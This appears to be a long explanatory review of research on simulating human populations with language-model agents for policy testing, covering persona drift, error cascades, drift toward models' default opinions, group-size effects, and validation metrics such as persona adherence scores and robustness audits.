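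Caricatured agents would overstate how many people join a partisan protest and how bitterly they respond to a ban on it, while the average persona produces the opposite error. Removing partisan statements from the personas does not reliably produce the right amount of hostility either. With all three kinds of statement removed, 46.0% of Democratic agents said they would follow a member of the other party online, compared with 33% of liberals in a study of Twitter users. The figure for Republican agents was 22.4%, close to the 20% of conservatives in that study. By then, the gap in feelings between the parties had fallen below the gap in the survey.

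## How does an agent's error become a wrong policy conclusion?

A simulation can misjudge all of its agents and still estimate a policy's effect correctly, as long as it misjudges them by the same amount with and without the policy. If b₁ is the error in the average outcome with the policy and b₀ the error without it, then

simulated effect = true effect + (b₁ − b₀)

Suppose a $50 payment would cut vaccine refusal in a town from 45% to 38%, but the simulated agents are too agreeable. If the simulation underestimates refusal by 10 percentage points without the payment but only 4 with it, it shows refusal falling only from 35% to 34%, and the payment looks like a waste of money.

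The two errors can differ because outcomes have limits. In a town where the payment would cut refusal from 12% to 5%, agents that are 10 percentage points too agreeable start at 2%, so their refusal rate cannot fall by more than two points. Zheng and colleagues ran into such a limit when they simulated a shared resource, such as a fishery, to test whether agents would take less if everyone could see how much each of them took. With or without this policy, the agents took about 68 of the 80 units in the first round, and only 4 to 5% of the stock was left after the second. The final difference was zero, but with so little stock left, the policy had almost no room to have an effect.

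### The policy changes the simulated person

In a field trial, the participants exist before anyone offers them a payment, and random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. An agent has only the details in its prompt, and in the run with the policy, the model makes up the rest after the policy has been described. Besides starting conversations about invented debts, an offer of $50 may therefore lead the model to simulate Rosa as someone who is short of money, even if her agent never mentions it.

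Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated the problem with 40 supermarket products. They set each product at 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price, and asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details missing from the prompt. When the price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a longer shelf life. These details may well vary with price in real shops, but a researcher needs to hold them constant to measure the effect of price alone.

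Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether the customer would buy the product, and put similar questions to about 1,000 Americans. The human respondents bought less as the price rose. The simulated customers bought most at mid-range prices and less at lower and higher ones, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero. In a simulation with these customers, a tax on a cheap soft drink could appear to increase sales.

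A better model would not necessarily solve the problem, because the prompt can be read as either of two questions. One is what customers do when a shop happens to charge $8, and the other is what they would do if a researcher set the price at $8 and changed nothing else. The correct answers differ, so no single answer is right for both. Models learn mostly from descriptions of the world as it is, so they are likely to answer the first question.

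Adding missing details to the prompt, such as the customer's age and income, made the simulated demand more realistic, but not fully. When the prompt also gave the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often don't compare prices. In another test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of personal characteristics in stages from 14 to 30. The error fell at first and then rose, possibly because the model gave too much weight to details that people would ignore.

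When they told the model about the experiment, including the range from which the researcher drew prices at random, the error fell in every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. GPT-4o mini's predictions of how many people would buy were still off by 40 percentage points on average, down from 53. The new prompt also told the model to act as an expert in predicting customers' behavior instead of as a customer, so part of the gain may come from the switch from emulation to estimation. Agents that have to talk to each other as residents of a town cannot make that switch. Describing the experiment may also lead a model to repeat a textbook result, as gpt-oss-120B seems to have done when Bose's prompt mentioned Asch.

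*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found related changes in newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. It calls the problem user drift, because the same persona can become a different person in each run. Suppose 60% of agents who are short of money refuse a vaccine, compared with 40% of the others, and a payment changes neither figure. If the model treats 30% of the agents as short of money without the payment, refusal is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%. If mentioning the payment raises that share to 60%, refusal is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%. The payment appears to increase refusal by six percentage points, but only because the model treats more agents as short of money.

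Lin and colleagues tested for drift by asking simulated people about things the treatment should not have changed, such as race, citizenship and political party. The treatment was a leading statement before a survey question in one experiment, and an AI assistant's praise or criticism of a book or film in others. The answers often differed substantially between the two versions of an experiment. Adding region, income, education and marital status to the personas at first made the drift worse in several models, but adding answers to questions closely related to the topic usually reduced it. The estimated treatment effects also changed as the researchers added details, then stabilized.

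Drift may grow as models get better at inferring what a prompt leaves out. The two smallest and oldest models drifted very little in the film experiment, but one of them, Gemma 3 4B, drifted unusually far in the survey experiment. Lin and colleagues did not compare their estimates with results from a human experiment, so nobody knows whether the adjusted estimates were closer to the truth. Some of their test questions are also imperfect, since a leading statement might change real people's answers to other political questions too.

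Researchers can themselves introduce differences other than the one they want to study. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that prompted simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and simulated Americans in English, so the language might explain any difference between the cultures. Similarly, a model update between the run without a policy and the run with it might explain a difference that researchers attribute to the policy.

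### The right beliefs and the wrong actions

Even if each agent remains the same person in both runs, it may not act as that person would. Zheng and colleagues analyse this with a diagram called Coleman's boat. It traces how a policy changes people's circumstances and beliefs, how people act on them, and how their actions combine into a group outcome. In what the researchers call a "bias cascade", errors arise along this path and build up until the simulated effect differs from the real one.

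Their first proposition is that agents can have the right beliefs and still take the wrong actions. The probability of an action a is

P(a | m) = Σ ρ(a | z, m) × Q(z | m)

Here m is 1 with the policy and 0 without it, and z is a person's state (their circumstances, beliefs and goals). Q is the probability of each state, and ρ is the probability that someone in that state takes the action. The sum runs over all states. A simulation can match Q exactly and still get ρ wrong.

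A simulation can get a policy's effect wrong even when its agents hold the same beliefs as people. In one example, a policy raises the share of people who think cooperation is worthwhile from 1/4 to 3/4. People cooperate if they think it is worthwhile and not otherwise, so the cooperation rate also rises from 1/4 to 3/4, a true effect of 1/2. The agents hold the same beliefs but always cooperate, so their rate is 1 with and without the policy and the simulated effect is 0. Zheng and colleagues suggest that alignment causes such behaviour. A survey of the agents' beliefs would not reveal the error, because their answers would match people's in both runs.

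In one simulation, 12 agents read a comment about longer library hours during exams and could vote it up, vote it down or abstain. In the original human experiment, comments that started with one upvote went on to receive more upvotes. The language model behind the agents predicted this when asked, but all 12 agents voted the comment up whether it started at −1, 0 or +1. The final scores were 11, 12 and 13, so the starting score had no effect on later votes in the simulation.

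### The right actions and the wrong group outcome

The second proposition is that agents can take each action as often as people do and still produce the wrong effect on the group. The proof uses two people who each choose between two options. For example, suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, can share a lift to the clinic if they go on the same day. Each first picks Saturday or Sunday at random, and Ana always keeps her choice. Without the policy, Ben doesn't know which day Ana chose and keeps his own. With the policy, he sees her choice before making his final decision. A person in Ben's position then picks the same day as Ana, while the agent simulating him picks the other day.

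The table lists the four equally likely pairs of first choices, with Ana's day before Ben's, and the final choices that follow.

| First choices | Final, no policy | Final, people with policy | Final, agents with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat, Sat | Sat, Sat | Sat, Sat | Sat, Sun |
| Sat, Sun | Sat, Sun | Sat, Sat | Sat, Sun |
| Sun, Sat | Sun, Sat | Sun, Sun | Sun, Sat |
| Sun, Sun | Sun, Sun | Sun, Sun | Sun, Sat |
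| **Chance of sharing a lift** | **1/2** | **1** | **0** |

The policy raises the chance of a shared lift by 1/2 among people and lowers it by 1/2 among agents. Yet Ana and Ben each choose Saturday half the time in every column. A researcher who checked only how often each agent chose each day would find that the agents match people exactly, and would then recommend against a policy that works.

Simulated agents that decline to adopt something new can reverse the result of a human experiment on how it spreads. In the original experiment, adoption was higher in clustered networks, where people's contacts tend to know each other, than in random ones. The simulation had 16 agents with four contacts each. Two agents started as adopters, and the others heard about the new thing only from contacts who had adopted it. In one run, half of the agents that heard about it in each network adopted it.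 But the news reached all 14 of the other agents in the random network and only eight in the clustered one, because the agents linking the cluster to everyone else declined to adopt. Final adoption among those 14 was 50% in the random network and 29% in the clustered one. Over five runs, the clustered network did better once, tied once and did worse three times.

### How often is the direction wrong?

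These simulations belong to REFLEX, a set of 30 tests that Zheng and colleagues based on classic experiments in economics, psychology and other social sciences. They ran each test with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, and five samples of agents per model. The groups had 4 to 16 agents, whose personas came from a personality survey of 2,185 adults. Agents saw only what a participant in their position would see, and fixed rules determined the consequences of their actions.

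The researchers also described each experiment to the same models and asked them to predict the direction of the effect. They scored both tasks in the same way:

score = share of results in the right direction − share in the reversed direction

GLM-5.3 did best at both tasks. When asked directly, it predicted an average of 27.6 of the 30 directions correctly and reversed 2.2, for a score of (27.6 − 2.2) ÷ 30 = 0.847. Its simulations got 19.8 right and reversed 6.2, for a score of 0.453. All eight models did worse at simulating effects than at predicting them, and the lowest simulation score was 0.140. Each model reversed between 21% and 35% of the effects it simulated.

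The subject of the experiment also made a large difference. These are the averages across the eight models:

| Subject | Experiments | Predicting | Simulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets, reputation and labour | 3 | 0.992 | 0.533 |
| Social psychology and groups | 6 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| Behavioural economics | 7 | 0.839 | 0.300 |
| Political economy | 4 | 0.750 | 0.244 |
| Culture and norms | 3 | 0.717 | 0.150 |
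| Networks and communication | 7 | 0.596 | 0.011 |

In simulations of networks and communication, right and reversed results were almost equally common. This is a problem for simulations of rumours or health campaigns, which depend on who passes a message to whom. But some experiments worked well. For example, when players could pay to punish others for contributing too little to a common fund, contributions rose in 90% of the runs and fell in none.

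Rewording the prompt changed the score more than switching from the worst model to the best. Zheng and colleagues reworded the instruction that told GLM-5.3's agents what role to play, keeping the meaning roughly the same, and the score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 across five versions. Giving the agents GLM-5.3's own prediction of the effect raised the score only from 0.453 to 0.520, which could be chance. The agents' main problem was evidently not that the model lacked relevant knowledge.

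The right results were possible in the simulated worlds. The researchers tested this by having GLM-5.3 write fixed rules for the agents to follow instead, and these agents scored 0.853. But GLM-5.3 knew exactly how each simulated world worked when it wrote the rules, so the score does not show that people follow such rules.

The gap between predicting and simulating probably overstates the models' ability to predict effects. In 27 of the 30 experiments, the expected effect is an increase, so a model that always predicted an increase would score (27 − 3) ÷ 30 = 0.80. Only GLM-5.3 scored higher. The experiments are also famous, so the models may have memorized the results, which would not help them predict the effect of a policy that nobody has tried.

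The simulation scores have different weaknesses. Any difference above 0.0000000001 counts as an effect, so a trivial difference in the right direction scores as well as a perfect match, and a simulation that overstated every benefit tenfold could score 1. The scores can also be too harsh, because groups this small produce noisy results. A repeat of the original experiment with eight real people might sometimes go the wrong way too. But noise cannot explain all the reversals. In an experiment where players had to choose colours different from their neighbours', long-range links should have helped coordination, but on average they made it worse with all eight models.

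### Do errors build up along the way?

If errors accumulate, effects that take more steps should be harder to simulate. Zheng and colleagues assigned each experiment to one of four levels. At level 1, the policy directly changes what an agent sees or earns, and a single action determines the outcome. Level 2 adds one response from another agent or from the simulated world. At level 3, the outcome builds up over several rounds. At level 4, it depends on agents anticipating each other, pooling information or passing on knowledge.

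The published scores average 0.54, 0.34, 0.29 and 0.08 across the four levels. The researchers' regression also linked each additional level to a significantly worse result, but only in the 1,010 of 1,200 runs where the model had predicted the direction correctly when asked. The researchers take this as further support for the bias cascade, since the models seem to have encoded the right knowledge but lost it before the runs reached an outcome.

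That interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on an association across 30 experiments, and the researchers assigned the levels themselves. Only four experiments are at level 1, and one of them has a perfect score while another, the library comment, scored zero. Scores at level 4 range from −0.65 to 1. Many level 4 experiments also require agents to search for solutions or combine scattered information, which may be difficult for reasons unrelated to the number of steps. To measure where errors enter, researchers would need records of how the original participants' beliefs and actions changed at every step, and these experiments have no such records.

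### Three ways for an error to spread

Taillandier and colleagues trace an error through four levels. A property of the model, such as a tendency to hallucinate, affects how individual agents behave. Interactions between agents then spread or change the error, which distorts the result for the whole population. The researchers distinguish three ways this can happen, depending on how the final error relates to the original one. They propose these as hypotheses for future experiments and have not measured them.

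In linear propagation, the final error is proportional to the original one. If false memories in 1% of the agents shift the outcome by half a point, false memories in 2% shift it by one point. A researcher can deal with this fairly easily by estimating the original error and adding a margin to the result.

In amplification, a small error has a disproportionate effect. One form is

E ∝ ε^α, with α > 1

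where ε is the size of the original error and E the resulting change in the outcome. If α is 2, doubling the original error makes the final one four times as large. The protest model shows how abruptly this can happen. If the person who should march after one other person waits for two instead, turnout in the town of 100 falls from 100 to 1.

An error can also grow over time. If it grows by 10% a week, it is about 12 times as large after 26 weeks. Doubling the original error would still only double the final one, so Taillandier and colleagues recommend testing for the two forms of amplification separately. A researcher should be able to detect either form by repeating the simulation with small changes, because the results will vary widely.

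In contraction, the agents drift towards the model's default view, regardless of their assigned personas. For example, agents might rate their support for a vaccine mandate from 0 to 10, and the model's default might be 8. If each round of conversation closes 20% of the remaining distance to the default, a town that starts at 2 will reach 7.4 after ten rounds, and one that starts at 5 will reach 7.7. A policy that truly raised support from 2 to 5 would appear to raise it by only 0.3 points.

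This kind of error is easy to overlook because it makes a simulation look reliable. Small changes to the starting conditions fade, and repeated runs end in almost the same place, so the standard error is tiny even though the result may be far from what the town thinks. Announcing a policy might also move the default, say from 8 to 9. After enough rounds, the simulated effect would then be one point regardless of how the real townspeople would respond.

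### Debates that drift towards the model's view

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, observed contraction in small political debates. They had 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents debate climate change, racism, gun violence and illegal immigration. Between rounds, the agents rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, without seeing each other's ratings. A third agent, whose persona was only "You are an American", represented the model's default view.

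The default agent's ratings hardly changed, while the Republican and Democratic agents moved towards them. When the default agent was close to the Democratic position, the Republican agents moved the most. The same drift occurred when the default agent was absent, so its arguments did not cause the drift.

Two Republican agents talking to each other also became more moderate. Discussion among like-minded people often makes them more polarised, as it did in a study of Labour and Conservative supporters in England. A simulation with these agents would therefore underestimate how much a partisan online group could harden opposition to a vaccine mandate.

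The researchers then changed the underlying model's default view to test whether the agents' views would change too. They asked a partisan agent 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each and trained the model on them. After training on Republican answers, the agents, including the Democrats, shifted towards Republican positions. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect. Because the personas stayed the same, this is stronger evidence than the drift alone that the default view influences agents.

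The models, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, are long out of date, and each debate had only two or three agents. The experiment also doesn't show whether the default came from the original training text, alignment or both.

### Determined minorities

In a more recent experiment with larger groups, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, 2026) had 50 agents discuss a policy for ten rounds, with every agent reading every other agent's opinion and reasons. Opinions ranged from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Up to ten agents were campaigners whose opinion stayed at +2. The others started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move by one step per round. All agents ran on Llama 3.2, a small model, and the researchers repeated each version 15 times.

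The table shows how far the ordinary agents' opinions moved on average. The last column gives the result for the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula in which each new opinion is half the agent's initial opinion and half the average opinion of the others.

| Campaigners | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration rules | Climate action | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
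| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 0.47 |

With no campaigners, agents moved 0.66 towards supporting vaccine mandates, which suggests contraction towards the model's own view. On AI regulation, where agents barely drifted without campaigners, doubling the campaigners from two to four nearly tripled their effect, from 0.23 to 0.66. That looks more like amplification, so both can occur in the same simulation.

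Subtracting the run without campaigners does not fully remove the drift. After the subtraction, ten campaigners moved opinion by 1.47 on AI regulation but only 1.23 on vaccine mandates. The agents were already drifting towards support for mandates and had less room left to move. A health ministry could mistake the smaller shift for evidence that campaigning works less well for vaccines.

Berjawi and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible to a minority than the standard formula predicts. But the comparison is uneven, because the formula keeps pulling agents back to their initial opinions, whereas the prompt reminded the language-model agents only of their latest one. The study also had no human comparison group, so the agents might be more or less easily swayed than people. The campaigners always argued for the policy. A minority arguing against vaccine mandates would have had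 to work against the agents' drift toward supporting them, and might have had much less influence.

The ordinary agents adopted the campaigners' language more fully than their opinions, so anyone who judged the simulation by the messages would overestimate how much the agents agreed.

### Larger groups, more certain errors

Interaction between agents can amplify errors in a large population instead of averaging them out. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested this with a simple game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games, and play continues with new pairs until nearly every agent uses the same word. Neither word is better, so an unbiased group should settle on each equally often.

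In many cases, groups of 24 agents settled on one word much more often than the agents' individual preferences would suggest. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference the agents already had and sometimes created one among agents that started neutral. It could also reverse a preference. A single agent running on Llama 3.1 70B preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so tests of individual agents would have predicted the wrong outcome.

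Outcomes also became more predictable as groups grew. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 72%, 98% and then 100%. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. To simulate groups this large, the researchers recorded the model's word probabilities for every possible memory and sampled from these instead of calling the model each time.

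A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck matters less in a large one, where a slight bias in how the model responds to its memories decides the outcome every time. A policy simulation with thousands of agents might therefore give the same wrong answer in every run, and the researcher would probably trust it more than a 20-agent pilot with mixed results.

It is unclear how far this applies to policy simulations. The agents had no personas, and every agent in a group ran on the same model, so more varied populations might behave less predictably. In REFLEX, making the groups 1.5 or 2 times as large had no significant effect on the score. But these groups were still small, and the score counts only the direction of an effect, so it would not show whether an effect had grown.

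## Which errors can be found without new human data?

Comparing a simulation with people takes time and money, so researchers also need checks they can run on the simulation alone. Many have relied on impressions instead. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Subjective assessment was the main method of validation in 22 of them, including 15 that used nothing else. This usually meant asking people whether the agents seemed believable, or arguing without statistics that the results resembled a well-known social pattern. Some researchers had a language model judge the results, and in the worst cases the model judged its own output.

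Such assessments can miss many errors, because fluent explanations mislead readers and a familiar pattern may come straight from research papers in the model's training text. About half of the studies included an objective comparison with outside evidence, but the comparison did not always test what the simulation was meant to show. For example, confirming that agents' posts read like real ones does little to validate a simulation of how a social network's algorithm affects what people share.

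Most of the studies also drew their conclusions from a single run, partly because of the cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that 100 agents with 10 interactions each in 100 steps need 100,000 calls to a language model. At June 2025 prices, that came to about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheap model and $100,000 with GPT-4.1. (The review puts the second figure at half a million dollars, apparently by mistake.)

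The review's literature search dates from March 2025, so practice may have improved since. One person classified all the studies, and another reader might have reached slightly different counts.

### Rejecting impossible actions

Taillandier and colleagues recommend that the program check every proposed action against a ledger, its own record of who owns what and what the rules allow, before updating the simulated world. Suppose Rosa's agent books the last dose at the clinic. The program confirms that one dose is in stock, reduces the stock to zero and logs the booking. If a neighbour's agent then tries to book a dose, the program rejects the action, even if the agent describes its appointment convincingly.

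A ledger keeps invented doses and invented money out of the shared world, although messages about them may still reach other agents, as in Emergence World. It also does not check whether a possible action is realistic. If every agent in town books a dose on the first morning and the clinic has enough, the program will accept all the bookings.

When the program rejects an action or cannot read a reply, it must record a substitute for that turn, which can bias the result. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, simulated negotiations and recorded unreadable replies as opposition, which could only make agreement less likely. Andric therefore recalculated the outcomes with every replaced reply counted as a concession. The main results held, but those from three sets of runs with heavy use of reasoning did not. In a vaccine simulation, a researcher could count unreadable replies first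 as refusals and then as acceptances. If the change reverses the estimated effect of a payment, the estimate depends on the program's default rather than the agents' choices.

Exact bookkeeping can also make a simulation look more reliable than it is, which Taillandier and colleagues call "physics washing". A drought simulation might track a river's flow precisely and cap each farm's pumping at the legal limit, while the farmers' willingness to obey a ban depends on the wording of a prompt. The simulated river could closely match real measurements, but that wouldn't show whether the simulated farmers behave realistically. Taillandier and colleagues suggest rerunning the simulation with the language model replaced by a simple rule based on the same data. If the results are practically the same, the language model adds nothing to the explanation.

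### Scoring actions without the explanations

Taillandier and colleagues also propose hiding the agents' explanations from evaluators, because a persuasive explanation can make an odd decision look sensible. Evaluators see only logged actions, such as votes, payments and journeys, and analyse them with ordinary statistics. A transition matrix, for example, shows how many agents move from one answer to another between consecutive steps.

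Suppose Rosa's agent would accept the vaccine in week 3, refuse it in week 4 and accept it again in week 5, giving a moving reason each time. A reader might believe all three reasons, but the log shows only "accept, refuse, accept". If the transition matrix shows that 40% of the agents switch every week, that rate is suspiciously high. The total may hide the switching, because hesitancy stays at 45% if equal numbers switch in each direction.

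In their REFLEX experiments, Zheng and colleagues decide in advance how to calculate the outcome from the logged actions, so an agent that praises cooperation and then keeps its money counts as uncooperative.

However, the log can miss an agreement that agents reach in their messages. Andric's agents labelled each move, for example as a concession or a counter-proposal, and could in principle have kept labelling their moves as counter-proposals after agreeing. To check, Andric read the final turns of 15 runs logged as ending without agreement. Each contained an explicit rejection of some party's core demand, so these disagreements were real. Reading the text only after scoring the actions, as Andric did, prevents it from influencing the score.

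Hiding the explanations also hides wrong reasons, such as cost in place of distrust.

### Changing one input

A researcher can test whether agents respond sensibly to their circumstances by changing one input whose effect should have a clear direction. The researcher writes down the expected direction, runs the simulation with each value of the input, and compares the logged actions. The runs should use the same personas and random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a program's random draws, such as which agents meet. It usually does not fix the language model's word choices, so the researcher still has to run the simulation more than once with each value.

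For example, the town's agents might receive an offer of $0, $50 or $200. They pass if refusal falls from 45% to 38% and then to 30% as the offer rises. If refusal instead rises to 47% at $200, something may be wrong. Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers, who bought most at mid-range prices, would fail a test like this.

Changing a detail that should not matter, such as the name of the ministry's press officer, is just as useful. If that change alone shifts the refusal rate by five points, a seven-point effect of the payment is much less convincing.

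An agent may pass these tests by responding in the right direction only because the model's training text included claims that payments encourage vaccination, and passing does not show that the response is the right size. The expected direction could also be wrong, since a $200 payment might make distrustful people suspect a problem with the vaccine. A surprising response is therefore worth investigating but does not prove that there is an error.

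### Changing the wording, the seed and the model

A result should also hold when researchers change details they chose arbitrarily. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should test this systematically before drawing conclusions, and that claims about policies need the most thorough tests.

They demonstrated the problem with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. They presented this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table and ran each version 30 times with different seeds. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bullet list than when it was a paragraph.

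The team's follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives slightly revised figures. For each detail, the table shows the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation between any two versions.

| Detail changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
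| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, including Gemini's two differences below 36 points. But a team that used only DeepSeek might have concluded that persona format hardly matters, while a team that used only GPT-5.2 would have concluded the opposite. The comparison relies on the researchers' judgement that all three formats mean the same thing.

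Testing agents one at a time can misstate how much a persona's wording matters. Switching GPT-5.2's persona from the paragraph to the bullet list changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents, compared with 75 points when two such agents played each other. One likely reason is that when one agent cooperates slightly less, its partner responds by cooperating less too. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek by about nine points. Researchers therefore need to test alternative wordings in the full simulation.

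Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When they started with slightly more connections between like-minded agents, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%. They treat this as a limit on the conclusion, which applies only to similar networks, rather than as a flaw, because the structure of a network should affect who talks to whom. Sensitivity to the format of a persona is a flaw, since the format should make no difference. Their proposed audit card makes this distinction by classifying each claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

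Audits can give unstable results. In the first paper, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the separation between camps, but making agents active more often had no significant effect. The follow-up found an effect of activity but not of the number of posts. The first paper did not correct its significance tests for multiple comparisons, so some of its smaller effects may have been due to chance.

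Nobody can test every combination, and Ye and colleagues accept that a full audit would be too expensive for many teams. They recommend trying several alternatives for the details most likely to explain the result and reporting what remains untested. In the vaccine simulation, the wording of the personas and the announcement would be good places to start.

Agreement across seeds, wordings and models is limited evidence that a simulation is accurate. A simulation that drifts towards the model's default view gives nearly the same result every time. Different models can also make the same mistake, since their developers train them on much of the same text and with similar aims.

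### Do agents keep to their personas?

Taillandier and colleagues propose a persona adherence score:

PAS = (1 − R) × (1 − B) × A

R is the share of replies that are refusals, B is the share of the remaining replies in which the agent breaks its role, for instance by mentioning that it is an AI model, and A is the share of valid replies that fit the persona. If 100 of 1,000 replies are refusals, 45 of the other 900 break the role, and 684 of the remaining 855 fit the persona, then R is 10%, B is 5%, A is 80%, and the score is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.684.

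A researcher can calculate the score at every step to see how long the agents keep their personas. Taillandier and colleagues define the score's half-life as the time until its average falls to half its initial value, here 0.342. If that happens in week 12, results from week 26 deserve little trust.

The score should always be reported with its three components. A simulation with 31.6% refusals and no other problems would also score 0.684 but need a different remedy. An average can also hide refusals that come mostly from one group, such as the religious and less educated women in the abortion questionnaire.

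Measuring A is the hard part. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a test in which a simple text classifier, trained on 145,090 posts and comments by agents, had to identify which of 43 personas had written each text. It was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing. The agents clearly wrote in distinguishable ways, but an agent could sound like its persona and still make decisions that the persona would not.

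*MatrAIx* (2026) reports a test that also covers behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read records of agents' actions in surveys, chatbot conversations, websites and desktop programs, and judged whether the agents had displayed an assigned trait. The test also included personas with the opposite trait, for which the judge had to find the opposite behaviour. A judge that found the same trait in every agent would therefore fail on half of the comparison. Because the judge is also a language model, it may share the agents' biases about how a person with the trait behaves.

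Agents can score highly on fidelity to their personas and still form an unrealistic population, because a caricature of a Republican fits the description "Republican" very well. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that, of eight models, those with the highest fidelity to individual personas consistently produced the most polarised populations. All eight also showed what the paper calls "persona collapse", a loss of differences between agents. In one example, two agents with different personas both answered "neutral" to a sensitive moral question.

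### Do agents become more alike?

To track this during a run, Taillandier and colleagues propose a homogenisation index:

DHI(t) = 1 − Var(Xₜ) ÷ Var(X₀)

X is an opinion or behaviour measured on a scale, and Var is its variance across the agents, at the start (time 0) and at time t. If half the agents rate their support for a vaccine mandate at 3 out of 10 and the other half at 7, the average is 5, every agent is two points away from it, and the variance is 2² = 4. If the groups later move to 4 and 6, the variance falls to 1 and the index is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. An index of 1 means complete agreement, and a negative index means that opinions have spread out.

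The index measures only changes in spread. It would stay at 0 if the groups moved from 3 and 7 to 5 and 9, even though average support would have risen by two points. It would also fail to detect agents that were too similar from the start. A high value does not necessarily indicate an error, because people who talk to each other may come to agree. Comparing the index in runs with and without the policy would at least show whether the policy affects how quickly agents converge.

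### Does interaction make a difference?

Researchers often choose language-model agents because they can talk to each other. To test whether talking affects the results, Taillandier and colleagues suggest comparing these agents with replacements that occupy the same positions in the network and make each choice as often as the originals do, but do not interact. For example, if 60% of the original agents accept a vaccine, each replacement accepts it with a probability of 60%, regardless of what its neighbours do.

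Among such replacements, two neighbours make the same choice with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. If neighbours in the original simulation also agree about 52% of the time, conversation has not made them more alike than chance would. If they agree 70% of the time, there is more clustering than the acceptance rate alone would produce, because neighbours influenced each other or were similar from the start.

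To test whether two simulations are equivalent, the researcher sets a margin in advance, such as three percentage points, based on how much the results vary between seeds. Two one-sided tests then check that the difference is above −3 and below +3, and the simulations count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough to show equivalence, because noise can hide a real difference when there are few runs.

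This comparison works better for patterns such as clusters or chains of adoption than for total acceptance. If conversation raises acceptance from 40% to 60% and the replacements accept at the new rate, the totals will match by design, so the comparison won't reveal the effect of conversation. Even for clusters or chains, a difference shows only that interaction matters in the simulation. In the earlier example of the shared lift, interaction mattered for both people and agents, but in opposite directions.

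Taillandier and colleagues propose the score, the index and this comparison only as concepts and have not calculated them for any simulation. There are also no established thresholds, so a researcher has to decide how much error is acceptable for the question being studied before judging whether a persona adherence score of 0.684 is good enough.

### Varied behaviour with the same ending

Agents can behave in varied ways and still always reach the same outcome. Andric simulated five parties, including a public authority, bargaining over a regulation for up to 15 turns. If they did not agree, the authority would decide. Two scenarios concerned limits on banks' trading, and the third concerned who should be cut off first in an electricity emergency. On each turn, one agent chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave, and gave a short explanation.

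Andric asked whether a model simulates people better in reasoning mode, when it generates private reasoning before answering. Developers build such modes to solve problems, but a simulation needs a model that reproduces the range of things people might do. Andric calls these roles "solver" and "sampler".

Agents without a structured memory of the negotiation almost never reached an agreement. Across four model families, the authority made the final decision in 314 of 315 such runs, including all 135 with reasoning switched on. A ministry that trusted these runs might conclude that consulting the affected parties is pointless.

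Reasoning did change how some of the negotiations looked. Andric measured the variety of moves by their normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ÷ log₂ 5

Here pᵢ is the share of moves of type i, and H ranges from 0 (only one type of move) to 1 (all five used equally). A run with 60% counter-proposals, 20% opposition and 20% concessions would score 0.59. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 0 because its agents made a counter-proposal on every turn of every run. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.54 in the electricity scenario. Its agents softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves, but all 15 ended without agreement.

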